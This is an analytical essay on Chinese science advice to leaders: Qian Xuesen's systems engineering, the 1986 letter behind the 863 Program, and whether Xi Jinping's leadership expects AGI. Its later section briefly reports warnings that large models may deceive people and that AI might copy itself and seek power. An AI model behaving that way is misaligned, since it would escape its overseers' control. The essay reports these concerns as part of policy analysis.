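The x's are ratios without units, such as the share of an area that plants cover. Ma lets the a's vary with place and time, which makes forecasting difficult. The simplest case is y = a·x. If x is 2 and y is 6 this year, a is 3. If x is 3 and y is 12 next year, a is 4. The equation fits both years but gives no forecast for the third, because nobody knows what a will be. It can still be useful over short periods if the a's change slowly, which is consistent with Qian's rule about forecasts. Ma concedes that social science cannot yet fully calculate its predictions.

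### How officials came across it

Qian reached people in power in several ways. State television broadcast a long series of lectures on systems engineering in 1980. Qian spoke at the Central Party School, which trains officials for promotion, and in 1987 the school's press published a book by him and others on systems engineering for socialist modernisation. Hu Jintao's remark shows that this route worked at least once, since he read a report as a student and still remembered it about twenty years later as general secretary.

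Colleagues in office also helped. In January 1997 Song Jian, then still a State Councillor, and Dai Ruwei chaired a four-day conference on open complex giant systems in the hills outside Beijing. Ma's account mentions nearly fifty specialists, from fields as far apart as meteorology and philosophy. The conference gave the theory official respectability, though those attending were not the country's top leaders.

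Qian also wanted a new kind of official. In the 1990 account he called for about 200 "masters" of science and technology, who would understand the whole of modern science and its economic, political and social sides. He thought every Chinese person would need a master's-level education by the middle of the 21st century. Children could start school at four and finish at 18, with lessons by satellite. These proposals had no visible effect on the leaders. Qian still had their attention in 2005, when he told Premier Wen Jiabao that no Chinese university was run in a way that produced inventive scientists. Educators across China took up the complaint, which became known as "Qian Xuesen's question". It was much simpler than metasynthesis and did not require reorganising the government.

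### The national general design department

Qian's most specific proposal was a general design department for the whole country, like the one in the missile academy. It would bring together specialists from every field to work out overall plans and present them to the leaders. In the diagram that Ma reproduces, the department would cover ten kinds of work, including democracy, law, the economy, public health, ideology and the environment. Ma later expanded the list to 16 with Qian's approval, and then to 23, which took in almost everything a government does.

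Yu Jingyuan has written that Qian presented this proposal to the Politburo Standing Committee in March 1991 and that the leaders thought highly of it. Scientists in China rarely get such an opportunity. Yu wanted the meeting to have mattered, but he also admits that the department was never created, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

The briefing came at a good time, when Qian was in high favour after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Three months earlier, he had said in the *People's Daily* that China's individual achievements were great but that the country as a whole suffered from inefficiency and severe waste. Leaders who had just lived through high inflation and mass protests could easily have agreed.

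They probably did not act partly because China already had a State Planning Commission and every ministry had its own plans. A new department could either outrank them or become one more adviser. Qian had been more than an adviser at the missile academy. Gu quotes an order by Marshal Nie Rongzhen that Qian must attend the academy's Party committee whenever it discussed technical matters, and that his opinion was to prevail. A national department would have needed similar authority, including over law and ideology, and no general secretary could have granted it without giving up much of his own power.

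Admirers have since tried to match the department to existing bodies. One of Ma's charts equates it with the National Development and Reform Commission, the successor to the old planning commission. But in the same passage Ma writes that reforming the state along Qian's lines could shrink the bureaucracy, which implies that nobody had done it.

A better candidate is the leading group for reform that Xi Jinping set up at the end of 2013. Xi explained that comprehensive reform was a complex piece of systems engineering that one or a few departments could not manage, so it needed higher-level leadership. His reasoning is close to that of the 1978 article. But Qian had wanted specialists with models to prepare options for politicians. Xi kept the argument for central coordination but gave the job to the Party, through a group of senior politicians that he chaired.

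### What the leaders' language shows

Xi has used systems language throughout his time in office. In October 2020 he told the Central Committee that a systems outlook was a fundamental way of thinking and working, and the Party made it one of five principles for the next five-year plan. In his report to the Party congress in October 2022, he called for systems thinking, saying that all things are connected and depend on each other. The Party listed it again among its principles for reform in July 2024. But the systems outlook was not among the six principles in the Party's October 2025 proposals for the following five-year plan.

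Some outsiders take this language seriously as a guide to how the Party governs. Samantha Hoffman argued in *Programming China* (2017) that the Party's methods of social control owe much to the systems engineering of Qian and his colleagues. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force, published a study in 2024 of Qian's school and its place in Chinese governance. There are good arguments for Qian's influence. He taught the subject to officials for years, one general secretary remembered it, and no other scientist did as much to make "systems" a respectable word in Chinese politics.

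Officials' use of the term *xitong gongcheng* ("systems engineering") is poor evidence of Qian's influence, because it also means a large and complicated project. An official who calls rural schooling a *xitong gongcheng* may only mean that it is a big job involving many departments. In the speeches quoted here, Xi does not use the terms that belong to Qian's school alone, such as metasynthesis.

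The Party also had other sources for the idea. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, made universal connection a basic law of dialectics, and the 2022 report uses almost the same phrase. In the 1950s, Mao told officials to consider all sides of a problem and make overall arrangements. A planned economy also needs planners to check that there is enough steel to make tractors and enough coal to make the steel. Many leaders, including all nine members of the Standing Committee chosen in 2002, were engineers and could have learned about systems through their work.

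Qian's own account supports this sceptical view. He told the *People's Daily* that the crux of Mao's thought was to see issues as a whole. If so, the leaders had the main idea before Qian gave it to them. Song Yurong and Lü Chengdong praise his systems engineering for joining traditional Chinese culture and Marxism with modern science. But this mixture also means that a resemblance between his ideas and a leader's speech is not evidence of which came first.

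Specific projects raise a similar difficulty. In December 1990 Qian said that China should plan a land bridge of railways and ports from the Pacific to Europe. Chinese and Soviet workers had already joined their railways at the Kazakh border that September. His proposal may remind a reader today of the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of roads, railways and ports abroad that Xi announced in 2013, but Qian was commenting on a plan that was already under way.

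Leaders' actions are a better test of their beliefs than their words. Someone who believed in metasynthesis would want to hear from rival experts, insist on honest data, and change the plan as results came in. The one-child policy, which lasted for decades after its own officials had ruined the birth statistics, fails this test badly. So does the end of China's zero-COVID policy. For most of 2022 the government put controlling one disease ahead of nearly everything else, then in December it dropped most of the controls within weeks, before it had vaccinated enough of the elderly. The Party congress had endorsed systems thinking that October. This suggests that Xi's words put little constraint on him, though it doesn't prove that they are empty, since people often fail to live up to what they believe.

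Qian made the leaders' belief that the centre should plan for the whole country look scientific, and he taught a generation of officials to describe it in engineering terms, but he probably was not the source of that belief. He may have influenced Hu a little more, since Hu took office after two decades of fast and lopsided growth and wanted to restore some balance. But Hu mentioned the theory to explain a policy he had already announced.

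The Party today seems to value Qian more as an example than as a theorist. Gu's tribute, written for Qian's 115th birth anniversary in 2026, gives one paragraph to open complex giant systems and metasynthesis, which Gu calls a Chinese answer to the problem of complexity. Most of the rest is about Qian's patriotism, honesty and lack of interest in money. When Gu quotes Xi, it is about the spirit scientists need.

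### Machines with people in charge

Qian and Dai Ruwei thought of machine intelligence mainly as part of metasynthesis. Dai had joined Qian's Institute of Mechanics straight from university in the 1950s and helped translate *Engineering Cybernetics* into Chinese. He later worked on pattern recognition, including the difficult problem of getting computers to read Chinese characters.

By about 1990 Qian and Dai had decided that researchers should stop trying to build a machine that thinks by itself. They wanted an intelligent system that included people, and their slogan was to combine humans and machines "with humans as the main part". Qian divided human intelligence into two kinds, using terms from Chinese philosophy. *Liangzhi*, or quantitative intellect, covers calculation and step-by-step reasoning. *Xingzhi* is the ability to grasp the character of a thing as a whole, which he associated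 with art and experience. He expected computers to take over much of *liangzhi* and *xingzhi* to remain human. Dai similarly spoke of joining the human mind to the machine's high performance.

They had good reasons for this at the time. The expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from rules written by specialists, worked in narrow fields and failed outside them. Japan's government spent ten years on a "fifth-generation" computer that was supposed to reason, and ended the project in 1992 without one. A design that left judgement to people could be useful straight away, whether or not machines got better at reasoning.

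Qian still expected computers to change people a great deal. In 1990 he proposed a Chinese name for virtual reality, *lingjing*, roughly "spirit realm". He later predicted that the technology would be a major event in human history because it would extend the brain's power. At the end of 1992 he spoke of combining people's thinking, their knowledge and every kind of information in one great engineering of wisdom. He imagined graduates who knew the whole system of the sciences, let computers handle the facts and could learn a new profession in a week. Ma, who designed a school curriculum along these lines, thought a week was optimistic unless the new field was close to the old one.

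Qian's division of labour has held up poorly as a forecast, since computers can now recognise faces and write passable poems, both of which he left to humans. But his slogan also expressed a preference that people should stay in charge. Someone can hold that preference without accepting his prediction that machines would lack a certain kind of judgement, and perhaps hold it more firmly as machines improve. A leader today who insists on human control of AI may therefore sound like Qian without sharing his view of what machines can do.

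Qian meant the people in his hall to be specialists, with leaders above them who would choose among their plans. Ma's design for a national version has eight layers, with the computer network at the bottom, the experts in the fifth, and the leaders and the chief designer at the top. It has no layer for the public.

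## The 1986 letter to Deng Xiaoping that started the 863 Program

On 3 March 1986 four elderly weapons scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, urging him to keep China in touch with a new wave of foreign technology. Two days later Deng wrote a note calling for a quick decision, and by November China had a research plan covering about fifteen years, with a budget of 10 billion yuan. The plan became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter. One of its goals was an intelligent computer, so the program is also an early case of China's leaders funding AI on scientists' advice.

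### Star Wars, Eureka and the Chinese debate

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. It depended on lasers, sensors and computers that nobody had built yet, so other governments worried about the advantage it might give American industry as well as its effect on nuclear deterrence. In 1985 European governments started Eureka, a programme of joint civilian research. In *The 863 Program*, Liu Zhaohui (2019) names SDI, Eureka and a ten-year Japanese science and technology policy as prompts for the letter.

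SDI was a particular problem for China because China had so few missiles. A shield that stopped nine warheads in ten would still let a hundred through if the Soviet Union fired a thousand, but only one if China fired ten.

Before the letter, Chinese space experts discussed SDI at a symposium in Hebei province. According to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*, the rocket engineer Ren Xinmin said there that China must have its own manned space programme and space station as a symbol of true global power, and that it would fall even further behind if it did not start soon.

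Sceptics in the wider debate thought China was too poor to compete. They preferred research with quick economic returns and thought China could use foreign technology after others had paid to develop it. This was reasonable in a country with an average income of about 300 dollars a year. Deng himself was cutting the army by a million men and had told his generals to be patient about money.

Government policy was also closer to the sceptics' view. In a speech printed in Beijing Review (1985), Premier Zhao Ziyang said science reform should get scientists to support modernisation and apply their results to economic development. The reform pushed institutes to earn more of their income from contracts, which was a poor way to fund research that might take fifteen years.

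The weapons scientists therefore had a professional interest in a new national programme. The political scientist Evan Feigenbaum is the main Western historian of this group. In the subtitle of his article *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (Feigenbaum 1999), he credits "bomb makers" with remaking Beijing's priorities, policies and institutions.

### What the four men wrote

Wang Daheng, who drafted the letter, was 71 and had founded much of China's optical industry. According to Yin Chuanhong's short biography *Wang Daheng* (2023), he was a graduate student in nuclear physics when Japan invaded in 1937. He told a professor that he wanted to work in an arms factory because that was probably the only way he could use what he had learned.

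The others had also made their names in the weapons and satellite programmes. Wang Ganchang was the nuclear physicist who had taken a Geiger counter to the Korean front. Chen Fangyun had developed the radio systems that tracked China's satellites, and Yang Jiachi had developed the controls that kept them pointing the right way. In the usual Chinese account, Chen and Wang Daheng decided to write the letter after a meeting about SDI. Liu says they spent more than a month revising it.

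A proposal like this would normally have gone up through the Academy of Sciences or the State Science and Technology Commission, which Song Jian headed, and each office could have delayed or weakened it. The four men bypassed them. According to a widely repeated story, Wang Daheng gave the letter to Zhang Hong, Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Academy. Liu writes only that it arrived on Deng's desk. If the story is true, Zhang was more of a messenger than a sponsor. The four men hardly needed anyone to vouch for them, since Deng had supported the missile programme in the 1960s and knew what scientists like them had built.

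In Liu's summary, the scientists argued that high technology had become part of the contest between nations and that China could not stay out of it. They said that real high technology could not be bought, and that if China started late, it would be accepting backwardness and would find it hard to rise again. They wanted to use the experts China already had, who would train their successors by working with them. They proposed to "track" foreign work, on a scale the country could afford, so that China would have people able to understand and use a breakthrough when one came.

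Their argument about starting late can persuade a leader who has no idea which technologies will succeed. If tracking a technology costs C, the chance of its becoming important is p, and the country would lose L by missing it, then tracking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. Nobody in 1986 could say what p was for laser weapons or reasoning computers. But if a country that starts late may never recover, L is enormous, and tracking is worthwhile even when p is small.

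This argument's weakness is that it supports tracking almost any technology. It also exaggerates how permanent a late start is, as the scientists' own careers showed. China tested its hydrogen bomb nearly fifteen years after the United States and still became a nuclear power. They could have answered, correctly, that China caught up because it had begun training nuclear physicists long before, which is a good argument for a modest programme.

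They had better evidence that high technology could not be bought. Western governments restricted exports to Communist countries through Cocom, a committee in Paris. According to Fu Xianghe (2009), in *The Dawning High-performance Computer*, a Chinese oil-exploration company wanted a powerful American computer a few years after the letter. The US government allowed the sale on condition that the company use it only to look for oil. The computer stood in a glass room, and American engineers kept the key and watched everything the Chinese operators did. Song Jian called the glass room a disgrace to China.

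*China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (RealClearWorld, 2009), a Western retelling, claims that the four scientists warned Deng that decades of militarisation had crippled civilian science. Liu's summary does not mention this complaint, which would have been a strange one for them to make. The programme later prioritised civilian work, and someone may have mistakenly attributed that priority to the letter.

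### From the note to the plan

Deng wrote that the proposal was very important and needed a quick decision. He also asked for experts and responsible officials to discuss it and give the leaders a basis for deciding, a request that popular accounts tend to leave out. Du Xiangwan, who became chief scientist of the programme's laser work, writes in *Two Bombs, One Satellite and Innovation in Engineering* (2019) that the scientists had wanted such a review themselves. Du describes their proposal as a request for experts to assess China's strategy for high technology.

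According to Du, the State Council consulted more than 200 scientists in a review that took over half a year. The review was thorough about which technologies to choose, but it was less useful for deciding whether to have a programme at all, because many of the scientists could expect to work in the fields they were assessing.

On 18 November 1986 the Central Committee and the State Council circulated the plan's outline. Xinmin Weekly (2019) counts 15 themes in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information, automation, energy, new materials and "advanced defence technology". The leaders added marine technology in 1996.

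Biotechnology came first on the list of fields, which surprised even the biologists. None of the letter's authors worked in it, and Xinmin Weekly puts the output of China's modern biotechnology industry at zero until 1980. Its place on the list is good evidence that the reviewers did more than adopt the authors' preferences. But the authors' own specialities of lasers, space and automation each got a field too.

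Other lists of the seven fields, including one from Kankanews, a Shanghai broadcaster's news site, have "lasers" where Xinmin Weekly has "advanced defence technology". Both names make sense, though "lasers" sounds more civilian. Du writes about high-energy laser systems and the difficulty of keeping their beams focused, and the Americans hoped to use such lasers against missiles.

Officially, the plan combined military and civilian work, "with civilian work first". Xinmin Weekly attributes this principle to Deng, while Du says it came out of the review. The principle suited Deng's policy of putting the economy before the army, so the reviewers may have adopted it because they knew what he wanted. Either way, research that began partly as a response to Star Wars now also had to be useful to industry.

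In an often-told anecdote, someone asked Wang Ganchang during the review how much money the programme needed. He said that they should save what they could, and that 200 million yuan a year would do. The leaders approved 10 billion yuan over about fifteen years, or roughly 670 million a year, a little over three times what he had asked for. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about 190 million dollars a year, when SDI was spending around 3 billion. China's leaders were taking the scientists' advice to follow on a limited scale.

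### How officials remember it

The official versions shorten this sequence. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, names the four scientists and says that Deng, "with strategic vision and resolution", personally approved the programme. China Daily's *863 Program* (2009) doesn't mention the scientists and dates the programme's creation to March 1986, when only a letter and a note existed. The name "863" encourages this mistake because it commemorates the two days in March rather than the eight months in which hundreds of people planned the programme.

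Zhao Ziyang is also missing, although he was premier and his State Council organised the review. The Party removed him in 1989 for opposing the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and its histories have said little about him since. Leaving him out makes Deng's role look more personal than it was.

Du credits the programme to both scientists' strategic vision and statesmen's foresight. This description does not distinguish what the scientists contributed from what Deng already believed.

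### The intelligent computer

The information field included a theme on intelligent computers, modelled on Japan's fifth-generation project. As Gaines recounts in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Japan announced in 1981 that it would combine advanced chips, databases and AI in computers that could process knowledge and communicate more like people. Western researchers were shocked, then quickly followed. *The Merits and Faults of Fifth-Generation Computer Research* (Hwang Hye-ran, 1992) lists Britain's Alvey programme and an American industry consortium among the imitators.

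Chinese engineers were also paying attention. An article in a Beijing engineering journal, *The Fifth Generation Computer Is Being Developed in Japan*, described a three-stage project whose researchers, except the organisers, all had to be under 35. The computer would solve problems by inference, manage a store of knowledge and have an "intelligent interface" with its users.

Inference meant reasoning from written rules, as in the expert systems of the time. A programmer might enter the rule that a reservoir silts up if its river is muddy and its outlets are closed. The programmer would then enter the facts that the Yellow River is muddy and that the outlets of the Sanmenxia dam are closed. If someone asks whether Sanmenxia will silt up, the computer checks the rule's conditions against the facts and answers yes. Real problems need many more rules. If ten rules could apply at each step and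 the answer takes six steps, the computer may have to search a million combinations. The Japanese planned special hardware to search many of them at once.

The 863 planners originally wanted to build an intelligent computer as well. In March 1990 the programme founded a national research centre for intelligent computing in Beijing, led by the computer scientist Li Guojie. Before starting on its main machine, the centre and the programme's experts reconsidered the goal, and Fu reports a serious argument over whether to build an intelligent machine or a parallel one, which speeds up ordinary programs by dividing the work among several processors.

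The experts chose the parallel machine. The computer industry had settled on common standards, and they concluded that a reasoning machine outside those standards had little future. Ordinary processors were also improving quickly. If they doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times faster after a ten-year project, so a special machine that started out ten times faster than them would end up about three times slower.

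Parallel computers were better value than older mainframes, and no foreign company dominated the market yet. Much of the remaining difficulty was in the software, where the experts thought China had a better chance. They planned to run intelligent applications on a general-purpose machine. Li's research was on intelligent search, which was close to the Japanese approach, so his support for abandoning that approach deserves extra weight.

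*National Research Center for Intelligent Computing System*, NCIC's description of itself from the mid-1990s, lists parallel and distributed computers first among the centre's aims. The centre still worked on AI in projects such as machine translation and handwritten Chinese character recognition. It also invited foreign lecturers, including John Hopfield, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

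In 1992 the programme gave the centre 2 million yuan to build a parallel computer, Dawning-1. Chinese suppliers were slow and good tools were scarce, so Li sent five people to work in Silicon Valley for eleven months. They returned in February 1993 with circuit boards based on a commercial American processor. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) dates the centre's parallel operating system to 1992 and calls the finished machine China's first of its type. China had bought the chips and learned to do the rest, although the letter-writers had said that real high technology could not be bought.

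Li's team did so well that legends grew up around their machines. Science and Technology Daily reports that Cocom lifted its ban on selling China computers capable of a billion operations a second on the third day after Dawning-1 appeared in 1993. Fu tells nearly the same story about the Dawning 1000, which came two years later, but says the United States lifted the ban. Both versions support the idea that foreigners sell a technology once China can make it, but at most one names the right machine. Wang Daheng visited a Dawning computer and ranked such machines with the bomb and the satellite, though he was judging his own programme and so was not impartial.

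Top leaders seem to have had little to do with the change of direction. Fu attributes it to Li and the expert group, and Dawning-1's grant was one five-thousandth of the budget the leaders had approved. The leaders had agreed to let scientists explore intelligent computers as one theme among 15, which did not require believing that a reasoning machine was close.

### What the letter added

Deng had believed in the importance of science and technology for years. In 1978 he told a national conference that they were a productive force. According to Fu, he also said there that China could not modernise without high-performance computers. In October 1983 Zhao Ziyang told officials to study the "new technological revolution" abroad and prepare a response, and a year later Deng broke ground for an expensive particle collider in Beijing. When the scientists wrote in March 1986, the leadership had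 long been committed to catching up, though not yet to this particular programme. Deng replied within two days, which also suggests that he already agreed with most of the letter.

The seven fields came from the review, so they are not good evidence of the four scientists' influence. In the letter itself, the scientists argued that a country cannot wait until an advanced technology is profitable and then buy it. This gave Deng a reason to exempt some research from the 1985 reforms, which had encouraged research that paid for itself. Deng may have come to believe this because the scientists told him, or the letter may have reminded him of what he already believed, since he remembered how Moscow had withdrawn its advisers in 1960.

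Deng almost certainly knew the opposing argument, because his government's policy was close to it. But the sceptics do not seem to have had an equal chance to answer the letter. By the time the review began, Deng had called the proposal very important and asked everyone to hurry. An expert who argued that the money would do more good in village schools would have been contradicting the paramount leader. The later argument over intelligent computers does suggest that reviewers were free to disagree about technology. Doubters also questioned the laser project at one point, and Du quotes Wang Daheng as saying that a nationwide review then confirmed its value.

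The letter's main effect was probably to speed up the decision. Officials were already discussing how to respond to SDI, so China would very likely have had some high-technology programme by the end of the 1980s. Without Deng's note, the programme might have spent years in committees and ended up smaller. The scientists turned a general belief into a decision by making delay sound dangerous. It also helped that they asked for little money and that Deng could agree with them without admitting a mistake, whereas Mao could not have agreed with the opponents of the Sanmenxia dam without admitting one.

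The fear of falling behind lasted much longer than the foreign programmes that had aroused it. Japan's project ended without producing a reasoning computer, and the American government closed the SDI office in 1993 without having built a missile shield. Deng did not have second thoughts about accepting the letter. In October 1988 he told scientists at the new collider that China must have a place in the world's high technology, and *Strategic Research on Priority Funding Areas* (Wu Shuyao, Han Yu and Gong Xu, 1994) describes him as making the point many times.

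Deng's successor, Jiang Zemin, was more selective. He wanted China to try to catch up with the leading countries in only some fields, favouring those where it already had strengths, the cost was fairly low and a breakthrough could create new industries. This rule is more useful than the letter's because it gives a leader grounds for turning down proposals.

*China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum 2003) asks why a military approach to technology that grew out of the dangers of 1950–69 continued when China was safer than at any time since the 1840s. One possible answer is conviction. Another is that the programme had created expert groups, laboratories and careers that depended on it. Wang Daheng, the last of the four letter-writers, died in 2011. The 863 Program lasted until 2016, when the government merged it into a larger research plan.

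## What the precedents say about AGI beliefs under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping chaired Politburo study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, and in July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech. The term AGI does not appear in the official summaries of the two sessions or in the published text of the speech. Analysts therefore have to infer whether he expects AGI, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

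### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever in the global competition over science and technology. He told scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of the field and said that AI had to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

The 2025 session came three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. Xi spoke of both unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI point out that China's leaders had never before called the risks unprecedented. But Xi did not name a technology or describe a scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University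 found the message remarkably similar to earlier ones. She noted that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

The Shanghai speech was Xi's first in-person appearance at the conference since it began in 2018, according to Sylvia Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), Xi says governments must keep AI "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he asks how people will get along with "thinking machines". The Chinese wording is a little stronger; in an unofficial translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asks how humans are to get along with machines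 "when machines begin to think".

Someone who expects AGI might ask that question, but much of the speech suggests that Xi does not expect it. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a tool. He spent most of his time on open-source software, help for poorer countries and China's new international AI organisation. If he expected machines to replace most intellectual work within a few years, he would probably have said more about it, though perhaps not to an audience of foreign diplomats.

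Other officials have since been blunter. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. China's leaders have worried about the regime's security since long before AI, so its inclusion is weak evidence of what they expect from the technology.

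### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, combines *tongyong* ("for general use") with *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). It can mean a machine with human abilities, or just an AI system that does more than one job, such as the chatbots China already has.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. The phrase could mean a theory of AGI, or mathematics useful for many kinds of AI.

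The closest Xi has come to adopting the term AGI was in April 2023, when he chaired a Politburo meeting six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) counts the meeting as an explicit discussion of AGI. According to the official summary, the Politburo asked officials to value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), create a good environment for innovation and guard against the risks. But the summary gives the Politburo's collective position and does not define the term. ChatGPT was widely in the news at the time, so the members may only have meant products like it.

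In the five-year plan for 2026–2030, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI, including agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI (systems that control robots). The same sentence ends with a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the cautious verb "explore" may mean that Beijing doubts that enlarging today's models is the only route to more general AI, or that it does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

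*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, complains that the plan's drafters gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages and probably do not understand what the term means. A commenter replies that the plan still matters because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on it. This is a fair point about numerical targets, but the plan only calls for exploring a path to AGI, and governors will not lose their jobs for failing to do that.

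### AGI as a central aim of the state

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the fullest case that China's leaders are pursuing AGI. It treats the 2017 plan as the start of a steady progression. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" toward AGI, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025, the month of the second study session. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

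Jamestown's best argument is that research on general AI and the spread of applications support each other. Applications bring in money, users and political support, and the research gives China models it controls. If so, an official who talks constantly about AI in factories may also want AGI, and his talk about factories is not evidence that he doesn't.

The article is weaker as evidence about Xi. Jamestown concedes that he did not use the term in 2018 but says that his remarks "presupposed" the ambition. It reads his 2025 call to win the advantage in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but he could have said the same about narrow AI, such as systems that sort parcels or read X-rays. The article also cites an instruction from the industry ministry to develop both *tongyong* large models and industry-specific models, where *tongyong* plainly means "general-purpose". Several of the local programmes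 have the same problem. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industry, finds that Beijing's 2023 measures use the term almost interchangeably with ordinary AI and describe the usual support for computing, data and applications.

Another reason local enthusiasm is poor evidence of Xi's own beliefs is that provinces compete for projects they think the centre will reward. In July 2025 Xi complained that local officials always proposed the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should develop in these directions. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) presents this as a sign that leaders have noticed the dangers of unchecked AI development. But a leader who badly wanted AGI would also object to surplus data centres spread across thirty provinces, because he would want the chips in one place.

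### AI as something to use

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, makes the best case for the opposite view because she argues from what the government did. In DigiChina's collection, she writes that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. She concludes that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption.

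The State Council's "AI+" policy covers nearly every industry, and its headline targets are for how widely people use intelligent devices and agents (more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030). China could meet these targets without any progress toward AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption than about AGI, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same emphasis in the five-year plan.

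Xi's support for open source points in the same direction. If he thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, he would have good reason to keep Chinese models secret, as Mao did with the bomb programme. Instead he told the Shanghai audience to share. This isn't conclusive, because a company that is behind can also win users by giving its models away, and the government could stop the releases at any time.

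Loke's argument also has a gap. American export controls have kept China short of advanced chips. A leader who believed in AGI but could not get enough chips to race for it might do roughly what Xi has done, and promote applications while trying to make chips at home. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, says that China's leaders increasingly sense that the United States intends to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over their country. If he is right, they take the possibility of AGI seriously, whatever they call it.

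Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute suggests a position between the two. She thinks policymakers will accept whatever people end up calling AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. This seems the most likely reading, and the leaders approached the intelligent computer in the 863 Program in a similar way. Governments write phrases like "explore development paths" when they want to keep up with a technology without spending much. But Loke is right about the priorities so far, and nothing Xi has said in public shows that he plans around AGI.

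### Scientists with different worldviews

Chinese scientists hold several different views that an analyst might use to fill this gap. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs BIGAI, left a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 to build AGI in China. In 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the importance that "Two Bombs, One Satellite" once had. He is the closest present-day counterpart to the weapons scientists who wrote to Deng in 1986.

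Yet Zhu says in an interview in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most companies claiming to build AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise money. He thinks an AGI should grow up like a child. His own agent, Tong Tong, is a simulated child who began in a small room with toys on a table. Zhu's team then gave her a bigger room to move around in, a flat with parents and grandparents, a little brother, a kindergarten and finally a town. She has to work out what people want and how objects behave, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text.

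Zhu told a newspaper in 2025 that the field looked exciting but was chaotic in substance, and that the hype around large models had pushed basic research aside. He needs public money for a method the big companies do not use, so both his comparison with the bomb and his complaint about large models serve his interests. A leader who believed everything Zhu said would expect AGI to be possible and decisive, but would also think DeepSeek was pursuing it the wrong way.

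Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains more generally that people take isolated successes of AI, generalise them without regard to the conditions that made them possible, and so promise too much. Fu quotes the chief engineer of China's internet regulator as saying, similarly, that large models are still some way from being production tools. These remarks are from 2024 and 2025, and models have since become much more capable, so the speakers may have changed their minds. Fu calls such scepticism the prevailing consensus, but the survey behind this claim dates from early 2023, before Chinese companies had released chatbots.

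*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects more criticism of the idea that language models lead to general AI. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), by the same group, describes a wider range of proposed routes to general AI in China than in America, with robots prominent among them. The five-year plan's drafters named embodied AI and swarms of cooperating machines in the same sentence as general AI, so the scientists' arguments about how to build general AI have probably reached the ministries.

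Other scientists worry more that AGI will succeed than that it will fail. Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's AI college, warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, and spoke of "existential risks". Zeng Yi of the Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. So an outsider who says that "Chinese scientists" believe in AGI may be referring to Zhu's hopes or Zeng's fears, and is leaving out Mei.

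### Who spoke of losing control first

The belief that people could lose control of AI is the most testable, because both scientists and leaders have talked about it. In its strong form, loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it.

| Date | Scientists | Leaders and officials |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | | Xi wants AI to be "controllable" |
| May 2019 | A Beijing institute's AI principles call for research on risks from AGI and superintelligence | |
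| September 2021 | The science ministry's expert committee wants AI always under human control | |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi warns the UN Security Council of extinction | At the same meeting, China's ambassador wants people to be able to press a stop button |
| October 2023 | | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative nearly repeats the committee's words |
| March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists, Yao among them, meet in Beijing and propose red lines for AI | |
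| September 2024 | | A government safety framework describes AI copying itself and seeking power |
| January 2025 | | Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warns of reckless competition between countries |
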